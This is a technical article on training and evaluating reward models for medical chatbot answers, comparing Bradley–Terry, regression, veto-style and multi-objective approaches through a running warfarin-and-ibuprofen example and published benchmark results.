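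The scaled loss could help with dangers that many labellers miss. Suppose that 60% of clinicians notice the ibuprofen in answer B and call A much better, while the other 40% miss it and call B slightly better. The plain loss is lowest when A scores 0.4 higher than B. The scaled loss is lowest when the gap is 1.5, because each clinician who noticed the danger counts three times. The gap no longer predicts the share of clinicians who would choose A, but it reflects the danger better.

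However, the filter that Wang and colleagues used would remove some of these pairs. If two of three physicians call A much better and the third calls B slightly better, the filter discards the pair because their judgements are too far apart. The researchers also expect the scaled loss to resist labelling errors, because people rarely make mistakes about large differences. But a physician who overlooks the ibuprofen may sincerely call B much better, and that mistake would also count three times.

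### Ratings first, then comparisons

All the reward models in the comparison started from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Wang and colleagues tested them on RewardBench, where the overall score is the average accuracy across four categories. The table leaves out the easiest category, ordinary chat. In "hard chat", the model must pick the better of two fairly good answers. "Safety" covers refusing unsafe requests, and "reasoning" covers telling correct mathematics and code from incorrect.

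| Training method | Overall | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Regression on all five qualities | 92.4 | 85.5 | 94.0 | 95.1 |
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 91.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Margin loss | 91.5 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Scaled loss | 92.7 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Regression on helpfulness, then scaled loss | 93.7 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |
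| The same, with extrapolation | 94.1 | 85.7 | 95.1 | 98.1 |

Regression on helpfulness and the scaled loss perform almost equally well. The researchers conclude that the choice of method matters less than whether the loss uses all the information in the labels. Plain Bradley–Terry training, which ignores the strength of preference, scores 1.5 points below regression overall but 2.1 points above it on reasoning, where one answer is right and the other is wrong. It is therefore still worth considering for a medical team that cares most about factual correctness.

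With 2,985 test pairs, each overall score has a standard error of about half a point, so differences of that size mean little. For every method, the researchers saved several versions of the model during training and reported the one with the highest RewardBench score. Extrapolation moves the model's weights further in the direction in which the scaled loss had moved them, and the researchers tried almost thirty values for how far to go. The extrapolated model's score of 94.1 ranked first among more than 140 models on the RewardBench leaderboard in October 2024, but the gain from 93.7 is weak evidence that extrapolation helps.

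Wang and colleagues provide better evidence that ratings and comparisons complement each other. They converted the helpfulness ratings into pairs and used these in the second stage instead of the real comparisons. The resulting model scored 92.9, no better than the 93.0 of the regression model they started from, so the extra 0.7 points in the original run probably came from new information in the comparisons. Converted ratings also did worse when they trained policies directly with DPO. Reversing the two stages gave a score of 92.2. The Bradley–Terry model's scores ranged from about −35 to 5, so a regression model that starts from it makes very large errors at first when predicting grades between 0 and 4.

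A developer who wants to discard every answer below a fixed standard needs the regression model, because its scores keep the annotators' scale. They usually stay between 0 and 4, and a 3 still means "mostly helpful". On RewardBench, the best Bradley–Terry model gave scores from −33.5 to 2.65, and an answer that scored −15 was as likely to be the accepted one as the rejected one.

### Forty smaller models

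Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, got a very different result with the same data. They trained each of 40 language models, with 0.5 to 10 billion parameters, once with plain Bradley–Terry on the comparisons and once with regression on the five ratings. Regression scored higher on RewardBench for 37 of the 40 models, and its average lead was 13 points.

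| Language model | Regression on ratings | Plain Bradley–Terry | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon3-10B | 85.9 | 57.7 | +28.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 88.1 | 72.3 | +15.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.2 | 68.7 | +14.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.5 | 76.1 | +10.4 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 59.0 | 61.6 | −2.6 |

The Bradley–Terry scores are low. Fourteen of the 40 are below 60%, and guessing would give 50%. Ahrabian and colleagues report much more overfitting and instability with this method, which may mean that many of these runs failed.

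They suggest that the difference shrinks for stronger models and might vanish at 70 billion parameters, which would reconcile their results with HelpSteer2-Preference, but their own figures hardly support this. One of their two examples of a small difference is Gemma-2-9B, where the difference is above average, and the largest model they tested has the largest difference. Within the Llama 3.1 family, the lead does fall from 14.5 points at 8 billion parameters to 1.5 at 70 billion, but that comparison combines two studies with different training settings.

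The amount of data is a more convincing explanation. HelpSteer2 has roughly 20,000 answers with five grades each, or about 100,000 grades in total. The comparison data has fewer than 7,000 choices, partly because it leaves out pairs without a clear winner. The regression models were also trained for two passes over their data, and the Bradley–Terry models for one. With batches of 64, that comes to roughly 600 updates for regression and 106 for Bradley–Terry. The imbalance was similar in HelpSteer2-Preference, but it affected the 70-billion-parameter model much less.

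Nemotron-Cascade supports this explanation. It trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with the Bradley–Terry loss on 82,000 pairs, and the model scored 92.0% on RewardBench. Ahrabian and colleagues trained a model of the same family and size on about a twelfth as many pairs, and it scored 76.1%. The quality of the pairs and other settings also differed, but a small model can evidently learn well from the Bradley–Terry loss.

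How the researchers chose which version of each model to report may also have contributed. Ahrabian and colleagues chose the Bradley–Terry versions by their accuracy on only about 350 held-out pairs, which gives a standard error of more than two points. For regression, they also used held-out pairs to find the best weights for combining the five predicted ratings into one score, so the regression models benefited somewhat from the comparisons. Wang and colleagues chose versions by the RewardBench score itself, which would have hidden some unstable runs.

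### With only accepted and rejected answers

Neither of these comparisons tested regression on 0-or-1 labels. The regression models learned from grades, which distinguish a perfect answer from a mediocre one and a pair of good answers from a pair of bad ones. A medical team that replaces those grades with 1 and 0 loses this information and makes each answer's label depend on the answer it was paired with, so the team has no reason to expect a 13-point advantage. The scaled loss doesn't help either, because it is identical to the plain loss when every pair has a strength of 1.

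Only Sun and colleagues' experiments tested the kind of labels such a team has. Based on those experiments, a classifier is a reasonable choice when one policy wrote all the answers and the labels are noisy. If the pairs mix answers from physicians, answers from several models and answers with planted errors, Bradley–Terry training is safer. The team can check its pairs by counting how often answers from each source win and which sources they are paired with. It can also collect new pairs in which every source is paired with every other.

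Training a small language model on only about 7,000 pairs is also risky, since many of the models in the study by Ahrabian and colleagues failed with that many. Training on general pairs first, as the Command A team did, could reduce this risk.

If the team is still collecting labels, it could also ask for ratings. Physicians spend most of their time reading the two answers, so grading them should add relatively little work. MOOVE already records both labels and ratings, so its data could support regression on ratings followed by Bradley–Terry training. Regression can also learn from the many pairs with tied harmlessness grades, and it can distinguish a pair of safe answers from a pair of dangerous ones.

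The strength of preference is even quicker to record, but a medical team would have to change the definitions in HelpSteer2-Preference. Annotators following its guidelines choose "much better" when only one answer is correct, but also when the answers differ greatly in readability and formatting. A pharmacist could therefore rate answer A "much better" than both B, which recommends ibuprofen, and C, which is only hard to read. Reserving "much better" for errors that could harm the patient would let the scaled loss give those errors three times the weight.

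## What a single number can and cannot express

A reward model's single score combines safety and clarity, so it implies how much extra clarity makes up for a given loss of safety. In ordinary training on preference pairs, nobody sets this trade-off directly. It depends on which pairs the developer collected and which answers the labellers chose, and it may be one that no clinician would accept.

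### How the weights decide the order

The simplest way to study this is to treat the score as a weighted sum of three grades, each from 0 to 1:

$$r(q,a) = w_{\text{cor}}\,x_{\text{cor}} + w_{\text{saf}}\,x_{\text{saf}} + w_{\text{cla}}\,x_{\text{cla}}$$

The scalar head of a real reward model also computes a weighted sum, but of the numbers in the model's representation rather than of these grades. If some combination of those numbers rises with safety, the head's weights determine how much safety raises an answer's score.

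The table gives plausible grades for the three warfarin answers and their scores under three sets of weights, listed in the order correctness, safety, clarity.

| Answer | Correctness | Safety | Clarity | Weights 1, 1, 1 | Weights 1, 1, 3 | Weights 1, 1, 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.2 |

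B, which recommends ibuprofen, scores higher than C once the weight on clarity exceeds about 1.9, and higher than A once it exceeds 5. A beats C at any positive clarity weight. The developer of a general chatbot might find a clarity weight of 6 acceptable, because most everyday questions have no dangerous answer.

### Where the weights come from

With the Bradley–Terry loss, each pair pushes the safety weight in proportion to

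$$(1-\sigma(\Delta))\,\big(x_{\text{saf}}^+ - x_{\text{saf}}^-\big)$$

If the two answers are equally safe, the second factor is zero and the pair has no effect on the weight. A dataset in which no pair differs in safety therefore contains no information about how much safety should count, however many pairs it has. In a full network the weight will still change, because safety shares parts of the representation with other qualities, but its final value is a side effect of training on those qualities. This is a practical concern in medicine, since the clinicians in MOOVE rated the two answers equally harmless in 42% of choices.

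If correctness and safety always rise together in the training pairs, the model can't learn which of them led to the preference, just as with headings and good advice. The difference matters for advice such as "Take no painkiller of any kind with warfarin", which is false but wouldn't cause a bleed. To learn how to score that answer, the model needs pairs that compare it with accurate but riskier advice.

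A quality that differs in most pairs can also outweigh one that rarely differs. Suppose a developer has 100 correctly labelled pairs. In 95 pairs, the answers differ only in clarity, by 0.5, as A and C do. In the other five, the accepted answer is better by 0.5 on correctness and by 1 on safety, and the two answers are equally clear. If all three weights start at zero, the first update puts correctness, safety and clarity in the ratio 1 : 2 : 19. With those weights, B scores 19.5 and A scores 16.3, although every safety label was right.

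More training would correct this example, because the clarity pairs influence the weights less as the model learns to predict them. Under plain gradient descent on the three weights, A's score passes B's when the model gives the clearer answer about a 97% chance of winning each clarity pair. A model trained on each pair only once may never reach that point. It will get there sooner if the developer collects more pairs that differ in safety or counts each of them several times.

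Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, directly tested how the choice of pairs affects a reward model. They used a general dataset from Anthropic in which labellers judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They trained one reward model on each half and one on both. They then used the models to score pairs of replies, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply.

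| Training labels | Jailbreaks where the harmful reply scored higher | Agreement with labellers on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Each model trained on only one kind of label performed close to chance when judging the other quality. Combining the labels halved how often the harmful reply won, but that reply still won a quarter of the time.

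### A veto in one number

These results come from training on choices, but a single number can express a strict safety rule if a developer specifies how to calculate the score. *ProMedical* (Geng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), developed at the Chinese company Xunfei Healthcare Technology, sets out such a rule for medical answers. Each question has its own rubric with three kinds of criteria. Proficiency criteria cover accuracy and completeness, and their weights add up to 1. Excellence criteria, such as empathy and logical coherence, earn a bonus. Safety criteria describe violations.

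For an answer with a proficiency score of $S_1$, $S_2$ excellence criteria met and $S_3$ safety violations, the reward is

$$r = \text{clip}(S_1 + \alpha S_2,\; 0,\; 1+\beta) - \lambda S_3, \qquad \lambda \ge 1+\beta$$

The clip function keeps the answer's merit between 0 and $1+\beta$. The constant $\alpha$ is the size of each bonus, and $\beta$ lets bonuses count even when proficiency is perfect. An answer without violations scores at least 0, while an answer with one violation scores at most $1+\beta-\lambda$, which is 0 or less. An answer with a violation therefore never scores higher than one without. Setting $\lambda$ slightly above $1+\beta$ also prevents a tie when the answer without violations has zero merit and the other has the maximum.

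When $\alpha = 0.1$, $\beta = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 1.2$, answer A scores 1.0 if it has a proficiency score of 0.9 and one bonus. Answer C has the same proficiency score but no bonus, so it scores 0.9. Answer B has a proficiency score of 0.6 and three bonuses, but it loses 1.2 for its ibuprofen, so it scores −0.3.

The veto works because merit has an upper limit and violations are counted in whole numbers. If the rubric graded violations by severity, a small one would lower the score only slightly, and good writing could make up for it. Counting violations avoids this, but it gives a fatal dose and a minor lapse the same penalty if each breaks one safety criterion.

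Among answers that are not vetoed, the formula lets bonuses make up for lower proficiency. The ranking rule that Geng and colleagues use to label their pairs does not, because it compares violations first, then proficiency and only then excellence. With the values above, an answer with a proficiency of 0.8 and three bonuses scores 1.1 and beats one with 0.9 and one bonus. The ranking rule would prefer the second answer.

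A Bradley–Terry model could in principle learn a veto from choices, but only if the labellers were extremely consistent. Suppose 95% of them prefer a clear answer to an equally safe but dense one, which puts the two scores 2.9 apart. A dense safe answer then outscores a clear dangerous one only if safety adds more than 2.9 to the score, which means more than 95% of labellers must choose the safe answer when both are equally clear. Ordinary labels are unlikely to reach that level, since most of the physicians in Biro's study failed to deal with planted errors.

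A developer can also recover only limited information from the score. In the formula with $\lambda$ above $1+\beta$, each number of violations has its own range of scores, so the developer can tell how many violations an answer has. The developer can't tell what kind of merit it has, since 0.9 could mean high proficiency and no bonuses or mediocre proficiency and several bonuses. A Bradley–Terry score, which has no fixed zero, is even less informative, and a low one could mean that the answer is dangerous or merely hard to read.

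### When labellers want different things

A single score also has to represent the preferences of everyone who supplied labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a label but isn't part of the reward model's input. It can be the labeller's profession, the instructions they received or the patient they had in mind.

They prove that, with hidden context, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by their average win rate, which voting theorists call the Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair and a model free to give each answer any score. Write $p(a,b)$ for the share of labellers who prefer answer $a$ to answer $b$. Apart from a small correction for a term that keeps the scores finite, training stops moving the score of $a$ when

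$$\sum_{b \ne a} p(a,b) = \sum_{b \ne a} \sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big)$$

The left side is the answer's total win rate. The right side increases with the answer's score, so an answer that wins more often on average must have a higher score.

Suppose specialists and patients both label the warfarin answers. Specialists prefer C for its brevity but find A almost as good. Patients prefer B, find A almost as good and can barely follow C. The table shows grades out of ten that match these preferences, with average win rates for two mixes of labellers.

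| Answer | Specialists' grade | Patients' grade | Win rate, 55% specialists | Win rate, 55% patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 50% | 50% |
| B | 0 | 10 | 45% | 55% |
| C | 10 | 2 | 55% | 45% |

When specialists slightly outnumber patients among the labellers, the fitted reward model ranks C first, although nearly half of the labellers can barely follow it. When patients slightly outnumber specialists, the model ranks the dangerous answer first. A finishes second both times, even though every labeller likes it almost as much as their favourite, because a comparison records which answer a person prefers but not by how much. Ranking the answers by average grade puts A first in both cases.

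Regression on ratings converges to this average grade, which is an argument for collecting ratings. But Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that averages can give a small group with extreme views too much influence. Averaging also treats the patients' 10 for B as a matter of taste, when it reflects what they don't know about ibuprofen. A developer should probably take safety labels only from people qualified to judge safety, and ask patients about clarity.

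Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method that learns only from comparisons can always recover the order of the average grades, even with unlimited data. The Bradley–Terry order does match the order of the averages when the hidden differences between labellers are independent and equally spread for every answer. Safety in medicine is unlikely to meet that condition, because specialists and patients disagree about answer B far more than about answer A.

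Average win rates also give labellers a reason to misstate their preferences. If specialists in the mix with 55% patients claimed to prefer A to C, A's average win rate would rise to 72.5% and B would no longer come first.

### Several scores instead of one

A developer can instead train a model to return a separate score for each quality. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, put two heads on one language model. The first is an ordinary scalar head that learns from preference pairs. The second returns $K$ scores for qualities such as correctness and coherence, and learns from ratings $y_1,\dots,y_K$. Training minimises the sum of both losses:

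$$L = -\log\sigma\big(r(q,a^+)-r(q,a^-)\big) + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(f_k(q',a')-y_k\big)^2$$

The rated answers $a'$ don't have to come from the preference pairs. Because the heads share a representation, each kind of label can improve both heads' scores. A medical team could therefore combine many cheap preference labels with a smaller set of detailed ratings by clinicians.

The researchers tested this on general data, using 40,000 preference pairs and the ratings from HelpSteer2. With both, the scalar head of a 2-billion-parameter model reached 71.0% on RewardBench, compared with 64.2% when trained on the pairs alone. Its accuracy on safety pairs rose from 66.2% to 81.1%, even though none of HelpSteer2's five ratings is for safety. Some of the gain may come from having more data.

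The rating head also improved, from 66.0% to 79.9% in a model with 7 billion parameters. The abstract highlights that a 7-billion-parameter model beat one with 70 billion, but the margin was 0.2 percentage points (89.0% to 88.8%), and the smaller model was trained on the extra preference pairs.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a high score from the scalar head guarantees a minimum for the average of the rated qualities. In medicine, this guarantee offers less protection than it seems to, because an answer can have an acceptable average and still rate very badly on one quality.

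The best weights may also depend on the question. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes ArmoRM, which first learns to score several qualities and then trains a gating layer to combine the scores into one number. The gate could give safety more weight for a question about warfarin than for one about sleep. But it learns its weights from preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, so it still needs pairs whose answers differ in safety.

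*Multidimensional Rubric-oriented Reward Model Learning via Geometric Projection Reference Constraints* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to medicine. Its method, MR-RML, organises medical standards by dimension, clinical scenario and discipline. A language model writes questions and criteria for each combination. Language models also write the good and medium answers, while people make the poor ones by altering an answer so that, for example, it omits a drug interaction or gives a wrong dose. A strong language model then grades every answer from 1 to 5 on each part of each dimension.

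The reward model receives a question, an answer and a description of one dimension, such as the accuracy and safety of medication advice. It turns the question and description into a vector, which serves as an axis, and the question and answer into another vector $\vec{o}$. With $\hat e$ as a vector of length 1 along the axis, the answer's position on the axis is

$$o_{\parallel} = \vec{o}\cdot\hat e$$

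One part of the loss uses the Bradley–Terry formula to place good answers further along the axis than medium ones, and medium ones further than poor ones. The other part pushes poor answers further from the axis. Changing the description changes the axis, so one model can score every dimension.

Jin and colleagues used these scores to train a model with 32 billion parameters, which reached 62.7 on HealthBench and 44.7 on its hard subset, improvements of 45% and 85% over the starting model. But they had first trained it on the best answers in their data, so the reward model does not account for all of the improvement. They also state that the geometric method works much better than ordinary reward modelling, but publish no figures for that comparison.

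### A distribution instead of a number

Another option is to keep one quality scale but predict a range of scores for each answer. In one version of distributional preference learning, the method of Siththaranjan and colleagues, the model outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_a$ for each answer. The probability that answer $a$ beats answer $b$ is then

$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

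where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The spread represents disagreement between labels, so it remains even with unlimited data.

A cautious developer can rank answers by the low end of the distribution. Suppose B has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1 because some labellers noticed the ibuprofen, while A has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2. B has the higher mean, but its first percentile is −0.8 and A's is 0.5, so A ranks first.

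Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this kind of ranking on the jailbreaks, using another version of their method that predicts a probability for each of several possible scores. Ranking by the mean score placed the harmful reply higher 32.1% of the time, compared with 13.4% when ranking by the first percentile. Agreement with labellers on helpfulness was 66.2% either way. The standard model trained on the same combined data ranked the harmful reply higher 25.1% of the time and agreed with labellers on helpfulness 68.2% of the time. The cautious ranking therefore lost little agreement on helpfulness in this test, but it can help only if some labellers recognise the danger, because when everyone misses an error, the distribution is narrow and the answer looks safe.

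*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* takes a similar approach, predicting a probability for each rating on a fixed scale. Such a distribution can have two peaks. For example, B might have a 60% chance of a 9 from labellers who missed the ibuprofen and a 40% chance of a 1 from those who saw it. If A always gets a 7, B wins 60% of comparisons, but its mean rating is 5.8.

However, these comparisons would also fit a different pair of distributions, in which B always gets a 5 and A gets a 9 in 40% of cases and a 1 in the rest. B again wins 60% of the time, but now it has the higher mean. To tell the two cases apart, the developer needs either labels of absolute quality or comparisons with other answers. The paper therefore adds labels of good, normal or bad to some of the data and trains the model to place each answer in the matching part of the scale. On three general benchmarks,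 this raised average accuracy by only 0.3 to 1.0 percentage points, depending on the size of the model.

### Combining the scores

A program that returns one of sixteen answers has to rank them, and reinforcement learning needs one value for each answer to decide whether to make it more or less likely. Separate scores and distributions therefore have to become one number at some stage. Jin and colleagues add up the dimension scores, so good communication can make up for poor medication advice. Zhang and colleagues average the outputs of the rating head. A developer who ranks answers by a percentile also reduces each distribution to one number.

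Keeping the scores separate until then still keeps the rule that combines them visible and lets the developer change it without new labels. If an answer scores badly, someone can check whether the problem is safety or clarity. A separate safety check can also reject all sixteen answers, which a purely relative score can't do.

*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) objects that weighted sums let gains in helpfulness offset violations of requirements that should be non-negotiable. This happens with moderate weights, but a large enough penalty per violation prevents it, as the veto formula does. The paper also points out that changing the weights can't reach every trade-off. Suppose one answer is graded 1 for safety and 0 for clarity, another 0 and 1, and a third 0.45 on both. With any positive weights, one of the first two answers beats the balanced one. This limit applies only to weighted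 sums. If each answer's score is the lower of its two grades, the balanced answer wins, and the score is still a single number.

A softer version of the minimum has been tried in medicine. Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, trained policies at Apple with 5 to 17 criteria per question. For each criterion $j$, they measured how many standard deviations an answer was above or below the average of the policy's answers to that question, $Z_j$. They then combined the $M$ results into one value $A$, which satisfies

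$$e^{-kA} = \frac{e^{-kZ_1}+e^{-kZ_2}+\dots+e^{-kZ_M}}{M}$$

For very small $k$, $A$ is the average of the $Z_j$, and for very large $k$ it is the lowest $Z_j$. An answer that is 2 above average on one criterion and 2 below on another has an average of 0, the same as an answer that is ordinary on both. For the uneven answer, $A$ is −1.3 with $k=1$ and −1.7 with $k=2$.

The table shows HealthBench scores for models with 14 billion parameters, averaged over five training runs, with the standard deviation between runs.

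| How the reward is formed | Best point in training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the $Z_j$ | 20.7 ± 3.2 | 4.2 ± 8.4 |
| Soft minimum of the $Z_j$ | 25.4 ± 1.7 | 21.7 ± 4.4 |
| One overall score from the judge | 24.2 ± 1.1 | 14.3 ± 11.7 |

The soft minimum clearly beat the average. At the best point in training, it led a single overall score by only 1.2 points, which is within the variation between runs. At 7 billion parameters, the single score was slightly ahead at the end of training, 16.0 to 15.2. Separate criteria therefore helped only when the researchers combined them well.

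The soft minimum gives extra weight to whichever criterion scores lowest, whether that is safety or formatting, so it isn't a safety veto. Montero and colleagues also warn that it may amplify errors from an unreliable criterion.

### ProMedical

ProMedical, released by Geng and colleagues in April 2026, combines separate criteria with an explicit veto. They reduced 823,703 questions from nine public medical datasets to 51,990 by removing near-duplicates and questions that were too easy or too hard. Three language models answered each question. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the rubrics. Medical professionals corrected batches of 500, and the corrected examples guided the next round. Experts approved 96.4% of the final rubrics. GPT-4.1 judged the answers against the criteria and agreed with experts 93.2% of the time.

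The reward model receives one criterion $c$ along with the question and answer. A pair with ten applicable criteria becomes ten training examples, each with its own accepted and rejected answer, and the loss is

$$L = -\log\sigma\big(r(q,a^+,c)-r(q,a^-,c)\big)$$

B could be the accepted answer for a criterion about empathy and the rejected one for a criterion about bleeding.

The test set has 795 questions, which yield 3,625 pairs for proficiency, 1,650 for excellence and 230 for safety. Licensed physicians checked all the answers against the rubrics and agreed closely, with a weighted kappa of 0.88. The table shows pairwise accuracy.

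| Model | Proficiency | Excellence | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| PairRM, a general preference model | 79.4% | 81.7% | 60.4% |
| A medical answer checker (3 billion parameters) | 77.2% | 73.3% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5 | 92.1% | 91.9% | 77.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90.8% | 89.1% | 80.0% |
| ProMedical (8 billion parameters) | 90.3% | 92.1% | 87.4% |

The general preference model was good at recognising the more proficient answer but only slightly better than guessing at recognising the safer one. We would expect this when few training pairs differ in safety, although the comparison can't prove that the training data caused it.

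With only 230 safety pairs, the 95% margin of error on ProMedical's safety figure is about four percentage points. Its lead over the general model is far too large to be chance, but its lead over DeepSeek-R1 is just 17 pairs. The same process produced the training and test rubrics, so ProMedical, unlike the other models, was trained on the style of criteria used in the test.

"Safety" is also a broad label. The paper defines it as covering severe fabrications and harmful advice, but in its worked example, about exercise and heart rhythm, the safety criterion concerns discriminatory language and disclosing patient data. A model could do well on such criteria and still miss the ibuprofen in answer B.

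A test on another team's data gave a smaller gain. Geng and colleagues relabelled UltraMedical's training pairs using their own rubrics and trained a model on the result. Accuracy on UltraMedical's benchmark rose from 80.5% to 81.9% with no criteria in the model's input, and to 83.6% when the model scored one criterion at a time, so about half of the gain came from better labels. This comparison is uncertain because the paper gives the same baseline of 80.53% for two different base models, and Geng and colleagues may not have trained a separate baseline for each.

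The paper also reports that safety accuracy dropped from 90.3% to 81.3% when the reward model gave one overall score without criteria, and to 82.7% when a soft penalty replaced the veto. Both results favour the method, but the table they come from is unreliable because it lists 90.26% for safety, while the main results list 87.39% for safety and 90.26% for proficiency.

The researchers used the reward model and the veto formula to train a policy with 8 billion parameters. The formula needs a count of violations, which requires first applying calibrated thresholds to the scores. In the violation detection test, the reward model detected 86.8% of violations, and 91.5% of the answers it flagged did contain one. The remaining 13% of violations would go unpenalised. The penalty also cancels out when all eight answers to a question contain one detected violation, because training compares them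 only with one another.

Geng and colleagues compared this policy with policies trained using three other sources of reward.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench | ProMedical's own test |
|---|---|---|
| UltraMedical preferences | 46.3 | 69.5 |
| Rubrics as Rewards | 46.3 | 71.8 |
| InfiMed-ORBIT | 47.4 | 70.2 |
| ProMedical | 53.6 | 76.4 |

The HealthBench result is the best evidence for the method, because other physicians wrote that benchmark's criteria. ProMedical led the next-best method by 6.2 points, but the paper does not report a separate safety score.

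According to the abstract, the trained policy improved by 22.3% in overall accuracy and 21.7% in safety. But those numbers match the difference between the reward model and the untrained base model when both judge other models' answers. They therefore measure how much better the reward model became at recognising safe answers, not how much safer the policy's own answers became.

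## How accurately trained reward models judge specialised answers

Developers test a reward model on preference pairs held back from training. The usual measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of these pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score. Random guessing gives 50%, and a well-documented medical reward model from 2024 reached 80.5%.

In the study by Feng and colleagues, two physicians comparing the same answers agreed 74.1% to 76.9% of the time, depending on the criterion. A reward model with accuracy above this range doesn't necessarily judge better than physicians, because test sets often leave out the pairs on which experts disagreed, and these tend to be the hardest.

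### What pairwise accuracy misses

Pairwise accuracy gives a dangerous mistake the same weight as a trivial one. Suppose a test has 200 pairs, and in ten of them the rejected answer contains an error as serious as the ibuprofen in answer B. One reward model gets those ten pairs wrong and the other 190 right, so its accuracy is 95%. Another gets the ten right but misorders 30 pairs whose answers differ only in wording, so it is safer even though its accuracy is 85%.

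A developer could correct for this by giving each pair a weight $v_i$ for the harm that a mistake would do:

$$\text{weighted accuracy} = \frac{\text{sum of } v_i \text{ over the correctly ordered pairs}}{\text{sum of } v_i \text{ over all pairs}}$$

If dangerous pairs have a weight of 20 and the others 1, the first model scores 49% and the second 92%. Choosing the weights is a medical judgement, so it may be simpler to report dangerous pairs separately. ProMedical did this and showed that a general preference model was weak on safety.

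Agreement can also be high because one model wins most of the comparisons in a test. In *CLR-voyance*, Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues (2026) had physicians compare answers about hospital patients from the researchers' model and three others. Two orthopaedic surgeons preferred the researchers' model in 86% to 94% of comparisons, depending on the rival. Five language models judged the same pairs. The best, MedGemma-27B, matched the surgeons' shared choice 78.4% of the time, but its kappa was −0.03, no better than chance. The researchers' model also wrote about 8,300 characters per answer, while GPT-5, one of the rivals, wrote about 3,000. Always picking the longer answer would probably have matched most of the surgeons' choices between those two models.

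*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) points out that held-out pairs from the training source show only whether a reward model has learned that source's preferences. It therefore also tests reward models on other sources, where the questions and answer styles differ.

### Best-of-four accuracy, ties and calibration

*RewardBench 2*, which the Allen Institute for AI released in June 2025, tests whether a reward model can pick the one correct answer out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. A model's accuracy on this task can be much lower than its pairwise accuracy. If the correct answer beats each wrong one 80% of the time, it beats all three 51% of the time when the comparisons are independent, and anywhere from 40% to 80% of the time when they are not. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench.

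The benchmark has 1,865 questions in six categories. The table compares the highest-scoring model, which has a scalar head and 8 billion parameters, with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model that the researchers prompted to act as a judge.

| Category | Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1) | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Precise instructions | 66.3 | 61.9 |
| Mathematics | 77.6 | 89.8 |
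| Safety | 96.7 | 88.1 |
| Staying on topic | 98.4 | 80.5 |
| Ties | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| Average | 84.1 | 79.5 |

The safety score of 96.7% reflects whether a reward model prefers the right response to a potentially harmful request, such as a refusal, so it has little bearing on the warfarin patient's harmless request. The factuality category is closer to what a medical team needs, but two language models supplied its labels, so an answer with an error that both missed would count as correct.

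The ties category has 102 questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Every correct answer should score higher than every wrong one, and the gap between correct and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the correct ones. Suppose A and C are correct answers, B is wrong, and a reward model meant to measure only correctness scores A at 1.5, C at 1.0 and B at 0.8. The model meets the first condition but fails the second, because A and C are 0.5 apart while C is only 0.2 above B. Pairwise accuracy would not reveal this weakness, because the model ranks both correct answers above B.

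*RewardBench 2* tested whether its scores predict practical results by having 113 reward models choose among sixteen answers to each question from seven other benchmarks. The correlation between a model's score and the quality of its choices was 0.87. Scores were much less predictive of results in reinforcement learning. Across 17 training runs, reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies, and some of the highest-scoring ones barely helped because they came from a different base model than the policy.

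Calibration tests the size of the gap between two scores as well as its direction. A developer converts each gap into a predicted probability with the Bradley–Terry formula, groups held-out pairs by that probability, and checks whether labellers chose the higher-scoring answer in each group about as often as predicted. If the model is well calibrated, the developer can send pairs with probabilities near 50% to a clinician. However, calibration is measured against the labellers' choices, so a well-calibrated model can still favour answers with medical errors that the labellers overlooked.

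### UltraMedical

In *UltraMedical*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) published a medical reward model, along with its training data and a test set. The language models they used are now old, but few later projects describe every stage in as much detail.

They selected about 100,000 medical questions and collected answers to each from eight different language models. GPT-4 scored and ranked the answers. This gave 28 pairs per question, or about 2.8 million in total, and about 1.8 million remained after they dropped pairs with equal scores. The project cost around $20,000, mostly for GPT-4, or roughly one cent per pair. The physicians' labels and criteria in ClinAlign cost about 200 times as much per pair.

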